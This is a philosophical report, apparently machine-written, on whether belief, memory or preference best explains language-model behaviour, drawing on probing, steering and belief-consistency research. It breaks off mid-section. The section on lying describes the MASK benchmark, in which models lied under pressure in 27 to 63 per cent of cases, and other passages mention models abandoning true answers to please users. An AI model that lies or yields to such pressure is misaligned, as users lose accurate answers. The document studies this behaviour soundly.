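# Belief, memory or preference: which concept best explains what goes on inside a large language model

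## The three concepts and what it means for one to be primary

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people explain what the assistants do in the same words they use to explain each other. If an assistant advises a traveller to go by train, one observer might say it believes the train is faster, another that it is repeating what it has stored from thousands of travel pages, and a third that it prefers trains. These explanations use the concepts of belief, memory and preference, and the question is which one an explanation of a language model should start from. Here, all three words describe what a state does inside a system and leave open whether the system is conscious.

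### How a language model works

The standard design, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it, is a neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which carries a number called a weight. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far:

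P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

For instance, "be" should get a high probability after "To be or not to". The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result, building the answer one token at a time.

The weights stay fixed once training ends, and every conversation with the model uses the same ones. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text, so they differ from one text to the next. The context window holds the text the model can use when it produces the next token, including the user's question, any document the user has pasted in and the answer so far. An instance is the model together with the text in its context window, so two people who ask different questions talk to different instances with the same weights.

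Training has two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over text, often trillions of words of it, and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This yields a base model, which continues almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training adjusts the same weights further, first on sample conversations and then on answers that people have ranked, to make helpful, honest and harmless replies more likely. It also gives the model a persona, a character that it adopts through training or a prompt. Base models tend to drift between voices, as Shevlin (2026) points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, whereas commercial assistants keep to one character fairly steadily. It is therefore unclear what exactly would have a belief or a preference. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists the weights,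 the running instance and the model's stable preferences among the things a model's "I" might refer to.

The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does, and post-training optimises the network for more than prediction. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that talk of belief is pointless because the model only predicts tokens. To learn what the network computes on the way to its output, researchers have to look inside it. The rest of this report draws on two methods for doing so.

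A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammatical number. Researchers give the model sentences with singular or plural subjects, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about number, but the model might not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means changing the activations during a run and watching how the output changes. Millière and Buckner report that in a similar experiment in 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about number, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

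A belief must be capable of being wrong, and even the two methods together do not show that a state can be. Millière and Buckner suggest a further check, using a sentence with a singular subject for which the model produces a plural verb. Researchers test whether the probe reads "plural" from the activations and, if it does, push the activations towards "singular". If the model then produces the correct verb, there is some evidence that the mistake began with a false internal record rather than at a later stage of processing. Calling the record false still presupposes a theory of what the state is supposed to track.

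### Belief, memory and preference

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case, and most of what a person believes is not on her mind at any given moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then tells his daughter while they watch a video about molluscs. In functional terms, a belief is a state that takes something to be true and guides inference and action accordingly. A library that contains the sentence about snails doesn't believe it, because nothing in the library acts on it. Theories differ over what else a state must do to count as a belief.

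Memory consists of encoding, storing and retrieving information, according to a model that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls widely accepted. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to machines, counting as memory any persistent state that training or use writes into the system and that later has systematic effects on the output. Weights meet this definition, and the context window holds information for as long as a conversation lasts. In every kind of memory, the system has kept information it received earlier, whether or not it takes that information to be true.

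Memory can be defined too broadly to explain much. In its widest sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), it covers any change that experience makes in an agent's behavioural tendencies. Klein objects in *What memory is* that even the encoding-storage-retrieval definition finds memory, or its footprint, in virtually every mental state. The objection is strong for a language model because training has set every weight, so every output depends on something stored. Even a preference instilled by post-training counts as memory in this sense, and citing memory doesn't explain why the model produced one output rather than another. It is therefore more useful to define memory narrowly, as *information* kept from earlier input and available for later use. Anyone who cites memory as an explanation should be able to say which information they mean.

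A preference ranks one item against another from an agent's point of view, whereas calling something desirable evaluates a single item, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. In functional terms, a preference is a disposition to favour one option over another. Economists often summarise an orderly set of preferences as a utility function, which assigns each option a number.

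Philosophers usually distinguish belief from preference by direction of fit. The idea goes back to an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, summarised in Thompson (1998), *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list does not match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas the shopper would change what is in the basket to match his own list. A belief is like the detective's list, since it should match the world and is false when it does not. A desire or preference is like the shopper's list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, desires are satisfied when the world comes to be as desired and otherwise unsatisfied, which is different from being false.

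*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) rejects attempts to define the two states by direction of fit. One difficulty with such definitions is that an assumption made for the sake of argument also represents how things are, but it isn't a belief. Language models often continue stories and play parts, so a state with the belief-like direction of fit could easily be a supposition. Direction of fit works well for telling beliefs from preferences, but much less well for establishing that a model has a belief at all.

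It also gives memory no place of its own. Someone's memory of a ten-year-old train timetable may be perfectly intact, even though it would be wrong as a belief about tomorrow's trains.

### One recommendation, three explanations

Suppose a user in Paris has a meeting in Lyon and asks whether to fly or take the train. The model recommends the train.

Someone who explains this by belief would say that the model believes the train is quicker, counting the trip to the airport and the queue at security. The same belief should also affect the model's other answers. If the user asks when to leave home, the model should allow less time for the train than for flying. If the user mentions that a strike has closed the line, the model should recommend flying instead.

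An explanation by memory would identify a source. Perhaps travel pages in the pretraining text repeatedly recommended the train on this route, and the weights retain the pattern. Or perhaps the user wrote ten messages ago that flying makes him ill, and the remark is still in the context window. We can check by removing the source, which is easy for a message but hard for pretraining text. This kind of explanation doesn't require the model to treat what it has stored as true. The model could equally well have stored a fictional character's opinion that planes are always faster.

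Another possible explanation is preference. Perhaps the people who ranked answers during post-training liked advice that kept emissions low, and the model now tends to favour trains. If so, it should keep recommending the train even while acknowledging that the plane would be quicker, at least until the time difference becomes large. One could lengthen the train journey step by step and see where the advice changes.

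All of these could be true together, and a recommendation depends on both belief and preference. A model that believes the train is quicker will still suggest the plane to someone who wants to see the Alps from above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of a person who expects rain, who will take an umbrella only if she thinks it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. Similarly, a preference for quick journeys cannot guide a recommendation until something in the system represents which journey is quick. Memory may have supplied the information behind both the belief and the preference.

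Sceptics about machine belief use the memory explanation to rule out the belief explanation. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) compares a person and a model that answer a question about a New York subway route. The person recalls beliefs, such as which station the F train goes to, whereas the model retrieves stored information about sequences of tokens. This may be right about the machinery, but it doesn't follow that the model has no beliefs. Shevlin replies to arguments of this type with the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description. One can describe how people sense temperature by its purpose, by the comparison of signals from warm and cold sensors, or by the nerves involved, and none of these accounts makes the others false. A person's brain also retrieves stored traces when they recall where the F train goes. The sceptic has to show that the model's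 stored information doesn't function as beliefs, which requires evidence about what the information does.

### Four senses of "primary"

The primary concept is the one an explanation should start from. A concept may be primary because the other two can be defined in terms of it, because it predicts the most behaviour with the fewest assumptions, because it matches what researchers find in the model's activations, or because training produces it first. A concept may be primary in one of these senses but not in another, so later sections state which sense their evidence bears on.

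One concept can be primary in the sense that others are defined in terms of it, and economics shows that the primary concept can change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists once took utility, understood as pleasure, as basic, and defined preferring one thing to another as getting more pleasure from it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and took the ranking of options as basic instead. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, then constructed utility functions out of preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences through choices, without mentioning mental states, though economists have largely not followed him. The order of definition depended a good deal on what economists thought they could measure, and it reversed without any change in how people made choices.

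Belief and preference tend to be defined in terms of each other. Anyone who defines the belief that it will rain by what a person does has to mention what she wants, because the belief leads her to take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Anyone who defines a preference for a pile of wood over a crate of bricks has to mention what she means to do with it, and so what she thinks wood is good for. There is also a case for treating memory as primary, because on one common view a belief is a stored representation that plays the right role. That view defines belief in terms of storage, although most of the definition depends on what counts as "the right role".

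Primacy in prediction is an empirical matter. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put it to the test in three settings: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and how social science experiments turned out. For each of 500 cases per setting they asked a model for 16 outputs of different kinds, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed link was

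logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α and β are fitted separately for each question. The simplicity matters. With a flexible enough link, one number could encode any behaviour whatever, and success would mean nothing.

Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and a version with two hidden numbers did no detectably better. Weaker models were much harder to predict. These results support belief as a simple predictor, but they are weaker support for belief *over preference*, because the formula also contains something like a preference. The model becomes more likely than not to say yes once logit(z) passes −α/β (taking β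 as positive), and where that threshold should lie depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed illness is twice as bad as a false alarm, one should test at a belief of one third. In several of the questions, they told the model how bad the mistakes were or what threshold to use, so those questions can't show whether preference explains the answers better than belief does.

The evidence for primacy in mechanism comes from probes and steering. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small network that K. Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner report that probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations, and that when researchers flipped a square in this internal record, the network's next move changed to fit the altered board. A record that tracks the game and guides the moves looks more like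 a belief than like a stored list of games. Later work complicates this interpretation, since the network seems to rely on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent procedure.

How much this sense should count is in dispute. Shevlin calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts, meaning that people apply them based on stable behaviour and care little about the underlying mechanism. Mental imagery is a deeper concept, because someone who solves rotation puzzles without forming images does not count as having mental imagery. If belief is shallow, failing to find a tidy belief-like state in the activations need not refute a belief explanation that predicts well. Philosophers who think a belief must have a particular internal structure will disagree, and for them the mechanism nearly settles the question.

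Primacy in training seems the easiest kind to establish, because the stages come in a known order. Pretraining stores a vast amount of information before anyone ranks the model's answers, so memory seems to come first and preference last. Belief is harder to place, because next-token prediction does not obviously give internal states the function of being right about the world rather than about the next word. Mollo and Millière, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, hold that post-training can supply that function, since it selects internal states for their contribution to factually accurate answers. If they are right, and if pretraining cannot do the same, then states that can be true or false of the world arise in the same stage that teaches the model to favour some answers over others. Belief would then not come before preference in training, even if it predicts the model's behaviour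 well.

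## The argument that belief comes first

Nobody appears to have published a complete argument for starting from belief rather than from memory or preference. The argument below combines claims defended by different writers, none of whom has endorsed all of it. Wilder comes closest in *do llms have beliefs*. He thinks it is reasonable to say that language models have beliefs, because strong models behave coherently enough that describing them this way helps people predict what they do. But he doesn't rank belief above preference, and his argument doesn't involve memory.

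The argument has four premises:

1. What a model takes to be true explains its behaviour across many different prompts.
2. Storing information does not amount to taking it to be true, so memory leaves out part of the explanation.
3. Preferences concern options as the model represents them, and they vary with the persona more than beliefs do.
4. If a concept explains behaviour and the other two concepts presuppose it, it is the primary one.

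The conclusion is that belief is the primary concept.

### Support for the premises, and what would defeat them

Most of the evidence for premise 1 comes from Smolin and Wilder, who found that one inferred degree of belief predicts a capable model's answers to many kinds of question. Wilder points out that predictability alone is not enough, since a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He adds that we can rationalise any behaviour if we allow strange enough beliefs and preferences. For example, if a model says that the plane is quicker and then recommends the train to someone in a hurry, we could credit it with believing that people in a hurry secretly want to be late. To rule out such explanations, we need a standard for what a sensible agent would believe given the same information, and premise 1 holds only if the model roughly meets that standard.

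The premise would fail if a model's answer to one prompt were a poor guide to its answers to others. Weaker models are much less consistent in this way, so it is safest to apply the premise only to capable ones. The premise could also fail outside the one-off decisions that Smolin and Wilder studied, for instance if a model stopped acting on its estimates partway through a long task.

Premise 2 depends on the difference between a piece of information and the attitude a system takes to it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that believing an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal. A model might also merely suppose that one has happened, to work out what would follow. Someone who knows only that the model has stored information about an earthquake can't tell which attitude it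 takes, and so can't predict what it will do.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing memory with belief. Language models played text games, including one in which the player searches a house for objects in places such as cupboards and drawers. A separate program kept track of the game and answered the model's questions. In one version, the program recorded only what the player had seen. If the model asked about an egg that had not turned up yet, the program could only reply that the player had not seen it. In the other version, the program also kept a probability for each possible hiding place. With ten possible places, each probability would start at 1/10, and after four places turned out to be empty, the other six would rise to 1/6. Two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, did consistently better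 with the probabilities than with memory alone.

The comparison isn't quite fair to memory. The program with the probabilities also started with a list of the places where the game could put each object, so part of the gain may come from that extra information. In a further test, objects turned up in some places far more often than in others. Models that received only a list of the possible places did about as well by the end as models that also received the probabilities, but took longer to get there. In all these versions, the researchers wrote the program by hand and kept it outside the language model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a record of past observations can't replace an estimate of what is still hidden, but it doesn't provide any evidence that a language model forms such estimates itself.

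Premise 2 would be doubtful if a model behaved the same whether or not it took stored information to be true. One could test this by telling a model that a bridge has collapsed, in one conversation as news and in another as the plot of a novel, and then asking it each time to plan a drive across the river. If the plans were the same, memory would explain as much as belief does.

Premise 3 makes two claims, and the first has some support from definitions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. But some preferences seem to need no beliefs. For example, a model that always picked the first item on a list would favour one option over another whatever the items were. If most of a model's preferences were like that, the first claim would fail.

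The claim about personas is the least secure part of the argument. It would fail if changing the persona altered a model's factual answers as much as its choices, and Smolin and Wilder did not compare personas. Wilder leaves open whether a model that plays several characters is a single agent with its own beliefs or a platform that simulates several agents with different beliefs. If the model is a platform, its beliefs might vary with persona as much as its preferences do.

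### Why belief and not knowledge

AI researchers often say that a model knows things, but Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared this usage with philosophers' definitions of knowledge and found inconsistencies and gaps in it. Knowledge is a worse starting point than belief mainly because it requires truth, and language models are often wrong. Suppose a model tells the traveller that the last train back to Paris leaves at 22:00, and plans dinner and a taxi around that time. If the railway moved the train to 21:30 last month, the model doesn't know when it leaves. Yet its false belief explains the plan just as well as a true one would. An explanation based on knowledge would need a second concept for plans based on wrong times, even though the same process inside the model could have produced both kinds of plan.

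Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, chose "belief" for a related reason. They wanted to study the beliefs *of* language models rather than the knowledge *in* them. A model may contain a great deal of knowledge from our point of view, as a tide table does. But if knowledge is justified true belief, as it is traditionally defined, showing that the model knows something is harder than showing that it believes it.

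They also defend the word "belief" against people who would rather avoid it, quoting the philosopher Daniel Dennett on whether raccoons have beliefs. Dennett argued that we can call the raccoon's state a "registration" or a "data-structure" if we like, but we will still reason about the animal's behaviour exactly as if we had called it a belief. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* treats the same difficulty comically. A speaker offers to replace "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then "risk representations" and eventually "pseudo-probability vectors", and the audience objects every time. One reader replied that "belief" is still worse than the technical terms because it invites people to think of the model as a person. That is a good reason to be careful with the word in public, but it has little bearing on which concept explains the model's behaviour.

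Hase and colleagues also worried that strict definitions of belief would exclude many beliefs that real people hold. They adopted a definition from Newen and Starzak, which treats a belief as an informational state that is separate from any motivation but can combine with different ones. The definition also requires sensitivity to new information and some logical consistency. All of these properties can come in degrees.

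The models they tested did rather badly by this standard. These models had about 100 million weights, which is tiny compared with today's models, and gave consistent answers to paraphrases of the same question less than 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also edited the weights to change one answer and looked at which other answers changed. An edit that makes a model deny that vipers are vertebrates should affect whether it says they have brains, but not whether it says they are venomous. Many of the dependencies they found made no sense. In 2021, then, the case for using the word "belief" was stronger than the evidence that models had beliefs.

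In *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2024) proposes to keep the concept of knowledge but adapt it. She suggests that we can think of a language model as realising a certain type of mind with a certain type of knowledge, and asks how that knowledge relates to the ordinary human kind. This approach avoids having to show that a model meets conditions philosophers drew up for people, but it still has to account for error. If this type of knowledge requires truth, it can't explain the plan built around the wrong train, and if it doesn't, it seems no different from belief. It would be an alternative to belief if it were more like a skill, since a skill at continuing text is neither true nor false.

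Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge, in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined, and that this knowledge might causally explain what they do. Native speakers, for example, have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that they follow but can't state. If something similar explained most of what a model says about the world, premise 1 would name the wrong concept.

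### Lying

Some behaviour, such as lying, is hard to describe without mentioning belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent of causing someone else to believe it. One example uses the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. A model that believes the rate was 9 per cent and says so is inaccurate but honest. If the same model writes 11.4 per cent in a press statement to make the government look bad, it is lying by this definition, even though the figure is correct. A definition based on knowledge would miss this lie, because the model can't know that a true figure is false.

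Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples includes a prompt designed to pressure the model into lying about a fact. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, or the model lacks the information, they record no belief. Another language model sorts the answers, and its results matched hand labelling in 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150.

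Well-known models from early 2025 lied often, from 26.6 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A test that only compared answers with the facts would not have detected this.

The benchmark assumes, without showing, that models have beliefs. A sceptic could describe the results as a gap between answers under pressure and answers without it, but would then have to give up the distinction between a lie and a change in output. The definition of lying also mentions intent as well as belief, and Ren and colleagues build the intent into their scenarios instead of testing for it. Intent concerns motivation, so it is closer to preference than to belief. The fact that lying requires belief is therefore no reason to rank belief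 above preference.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as stated. Premise 4 requires both memory and preference to presuppose belief, but premise 2 is only that memory leaves something out. If anything, belief presupposes memory, at least if a belief is a kind of stored representation.

Belief and preference presuppose each other. Stalnaker defines desire in terms of belief, but a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which Wilder cites, starts from preferences. Savage showed that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the utility of each possible result weighted by a probability. We can then call those probabilities the agent's beliefs, which makes belief derivative of preference. The philosopher David Lewis gave priority to neither. In a passage Chalmers quotes, Lewis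 interprets a stranger called Karl by starting from the physical facts about him and solving for his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Chalmers treats belief and desire as the two standard cases, and observes that interpretability research has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge, which may make belief look more central than it is.

Even if the presupposition ran only one way, it wouldn't make belief the best explanation. Every fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why a particular warehouse caught fire. Suppose two personas of the same model agree that the plane is quicker, but one recommends the plane and the other the train. Their shared belief can't explain why they differ, but a difference in preference can. So if preferences do vary more with persona than beliefs do, this favours belief only when we want an explanation that holds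 across personas.

Premise 4 isn't an empirical claim, so defeating it would take a counterexample, and representation is a fairly obvious one. Belief, memory and preference all presuppose that the model represents something. Representation also helps to explain behaviour across many prompts, so by the reasoning of premise 4 it should be more basic than belief. Yet it makes a poor starting point, because concepts that everything else presupposes tend to explain rather little. For example, knowing that a model represents an earthquake doesn't tell us whether the model will warn people about one or try to cause one.

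A better version of the argument would drop the appeal to presupposition and claim only that belief is primary in prediction. Premise 1 would then provide most of the support, and premise 2 would answer the suggestion that stored information predicts just as much. Preference would remain a serious rival, and deciding between it and belief would require testing both kinds of explanation on the same choices.

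## What would make a state of a language model a belief

The case for starting from belief assumes that a language model can have beliefs. Whether it can depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Suppose a model says that Paris is the capital of France. A user replies that, according to the BBC, the capital is New York, and after some back and forth the model agrees. Did the model believe that Paris was the capital before the argument began?

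### Three theories of belief

On the representational theory, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role in the system. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) associates this theory with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. The model believed that Paris was the capital if something in its activations represented this and helped to produce the answer. The user's argument may have changed that state, so that the model lost the belief, or it may have changed only the answer, so that the model said something it didn't believe. The transcript would look the same either way, so a representationalist would want to examine the activations.

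On the dispositional theory, to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should say so when asked, and should also suggest a hotel in Paris to someone who has business with the French government. If the model abandons the claim when challenged, that counts against the belief, but how much depends on the strength of the challenge. A person who believes Paris is the capital might also waver if shown a convincing report from a source they trust, such as the BBC. If the model abandons the claim as soon as anyone types "are you sure?", it has at most a weak disposition to treat Paris as the capital.

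Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best. Its internal states don't matter directly. An interpreter could say the model trusted the BBC and changed its mind, or that it still believes Paris is the capital but wants to please the user. The interpreter would look at the rest of the conversation to choose between these. If the user then asks for a train from Lyon to the French capital and the model looks up trains to Paris, the second interpretation is better. If the model's behaviour is so erratic that no set of beliefs and desires fits it, it has no beliefs.

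Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" covers any state that we can interpret as a belief, whether or not it is a genuine one. The model might quasi-believe that the capital is Paris before the argument and New York afterwards. The term lets us explain what the model does without first settling what genuine belief requires. It doesn't help if the model is too erratic for any interpretation to fit, because then the model has no quasi-beliefs either.

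A change of mind can even count in favour of belief. The philosopher Grace Helton, whose argument Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, holds that a system has a belief only if it can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models do learn within a conversation, even though their weights stay fixed after training. GPT-2, for example, got better at a task as it saw more examples in the prompt, roughly as a system that updates probabilities correctly would. So it isn't a problem in itself that the model can abandon Paris. The problem is that models also respond to things that aren't evidence. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models and found that some ways of phrasing a user's belief persuade them more reliably than others.

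### Can a text predictor have beliefs about the world?

Murray Shanahan objected in 2022 that a "bare-bones LLM" doesn't really know anything, because it fundamentally just predicts sequences. On this view, its states depend on what text tends to come next, not on whether Paris is actually the capital of France. Herrmann and Levinstein reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that this argument infers how a system works from what it is for, a mistake Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model could similarly track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. For example, it would be hard to predict the next line of a physics textbook without representing some physics.

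Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a version of the objection that this reply does not answer. They grant that a model's states represent the world, and ask whether any of them are beliefs. If someone falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant, their belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with merely imagining it. In a base model, they argue, a state is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text. A simple but inaccurate picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the training text best. So even a true model of the world inside the network would not amount to a set of beliefs.

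Like Mollo and Millière, Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers. They add that connecting the model to the world through a camera could also change it, as could training it on text that its developers chose *because* it was true. They admit that raters reward answers they believe to be true, which may be false.

If this is right, the objection doesn't necessarily apply to the assistants that people talk to. It may not apply to base models either. Toads caught more flies when they had perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things. According to one family of theories that Goldstein and Levinstein survey, the function of those states is therefore to represent such things, even though evolution selected only for survival and reproduction. Training could likewise keep a state in a base model because it tracks where capitals are,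 even though the model is rewarded for predicting words. Hofweber and colleagues would say that the state still lacks truth as its own standard. But for belief in the functional sense, it matters more whether the state tracks facts and guides what the model does.

Another objection is that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that there is a causal chain from cats to the model, because cats cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes the model's activations. Contact also needn't be direct. A falling barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since a drop in pressure causes both the reading and the storm. They also point out that many current models process images as well as text, so the objection would apply only to some models even if it succeeded.

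*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models don't. If so, the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" means nothing when a model prints it, and could hardly express a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein treat the meaning of outputs and the existence of a psychology as separate questions. We can wonder whether French sentences mean anything when someone who knows no French reads them aloud, but that person certainly has beliefs. The premise that models lack intentions is also a claim about their psychology, so anyone who doubts that claim can reject the argument. If the argument is right, though, we can't simply infer a model's beliefs from its words, because a "yes" that means nothing can't count as agreement.

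Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the suggestion that models merely memorise answers. They cite a small network that learned a form of addition in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as one would expect from memorising. Later it switched to a general method and did well on both. In a similar test, Othello-GPT played just as well in a quarter of the game's possibilities that researchers had left out of its training. Training on examples can therefore produce more than a list of answers. These results provide less evidence about questions like the capital of France, which a model could not work out without a stored fact.

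### Four criteria for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for a language model's beliefs in its activations, and give four criteria for recognising one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it does, the more useful it is to call it a belief. They look at activations partly because researchers can see and change every number inside a model. They also doubt that bets, which economists sometimes use to find out what people believe, would work for language models. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it.

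In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to standard language models. They trained linear probes to find a single direction in the activations that separates true sentences from false ones. Some probes read the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to. Others read single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

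**Accuracy.** If a probe has found the model's beliefs, it should mostly classify true sentences as true and false ones as false. Because beliefs can be false, Herrmann and Levinstein apply this criterion only to questions on which the model should have true beliefs. Similarly, if we were trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language, we would start by assuming she is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. A state fails the criterion if it misrepresents facts that the model gets right in its answers, because then it can't explain why those answers are right.

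A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with truth, so success alone is not enough. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones over 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 per cent, which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth. Mendozza and Søgaard report that large models are strongly sensitive to truth, so the more recent evidence favours belief on this criterion.

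To count as beliefs, a model's states should be coherent. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the belief, and the same probe should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A probe fails this test if it labels "seven is larger than two" true and "two is smaller than seven" false. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is and that it isn't. Coherence alone is not enough to identify belief, because other properties of sentences are coherent too, such as being something most people in the West believe.

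Mendozza and Søgaard's weakest results were for coherence. They used probes calibrated to give sensible probabilities, and also tested probes on datasets other than those used for training, and found only moderate coherence across models. Larger models may not solve the problem. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) tested the consistency of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that size alone did not improve it. Further training on code and mathematics did, although the same models also made more logical errors. People are not fully coherent either, so a moderate result doesn't rule out belief. But the main reason for starting from belief is that one belief could explain a model's answers to many different prompts, and moderate coherence limits how far it can.

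**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the activations should work for every subject. A model would fail this test if the direction that separates true from false sentences about cities were useless for sentences about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence of such a failure from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Mendozza and Søgaard found that directions were consistent across subjects when the training data was diverse, which suggests the earlier inconsistency came partly from training probes on narrow sets of sentences.

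The criterion that a model must track truth in the same way for every subject is the easiest to doubt. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, meaning that its purpose is to make beliefs useful for us to look for. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we would have trouble finding them.

The model has to **use** the state to produce its output, in the way one uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper. That would be evidence that the state guides its advice. If the advice never changed, the probe would have found information that the model computes but doesn't use. Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering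 models along the directions their probes identified reliably changed what the models went on to do.

Checking whether a model uses a state is harder for beliefs than for grammatical number, because the behavior a belief should lead to depends on the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, although they would behave very differently. So a test for belief can require assumptions about the model's goals, even when researchers find the belief by looking at activations.

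Friedman and Duede object that readings of activations are too fragile to rely on without behavioural tests. The failure on negated sentences illustrates their worry. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, also found that models' internal representations of beliefs are brittle when the prompt varies, although editing the activations could correct some of the models' mistakes. This is a good objection to using a probe on its own, but it is less damaging to the four criteria, because the last of them is a test of behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein concede, however, that nobody has comprehensive tests for use across many tasks, and Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results don't remove the need for them. Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a model can produce statements it doesn't believe, which is one reason to look inside it.

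None of the four criteria covers change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a conversation, but they leave the question open. By these criteria, then, the model may have believed that Paris was the capital even though it later changed its answer.

### Calculating a degree of belief

A model might be nearly certain that Paris is the capital of France and much less sure what the capital of Australia is. Such a degree of belief is called a credence, and is expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes the probability that "Paris" is the next token in a text, but that isn't the probability that Paris is the capital of France.

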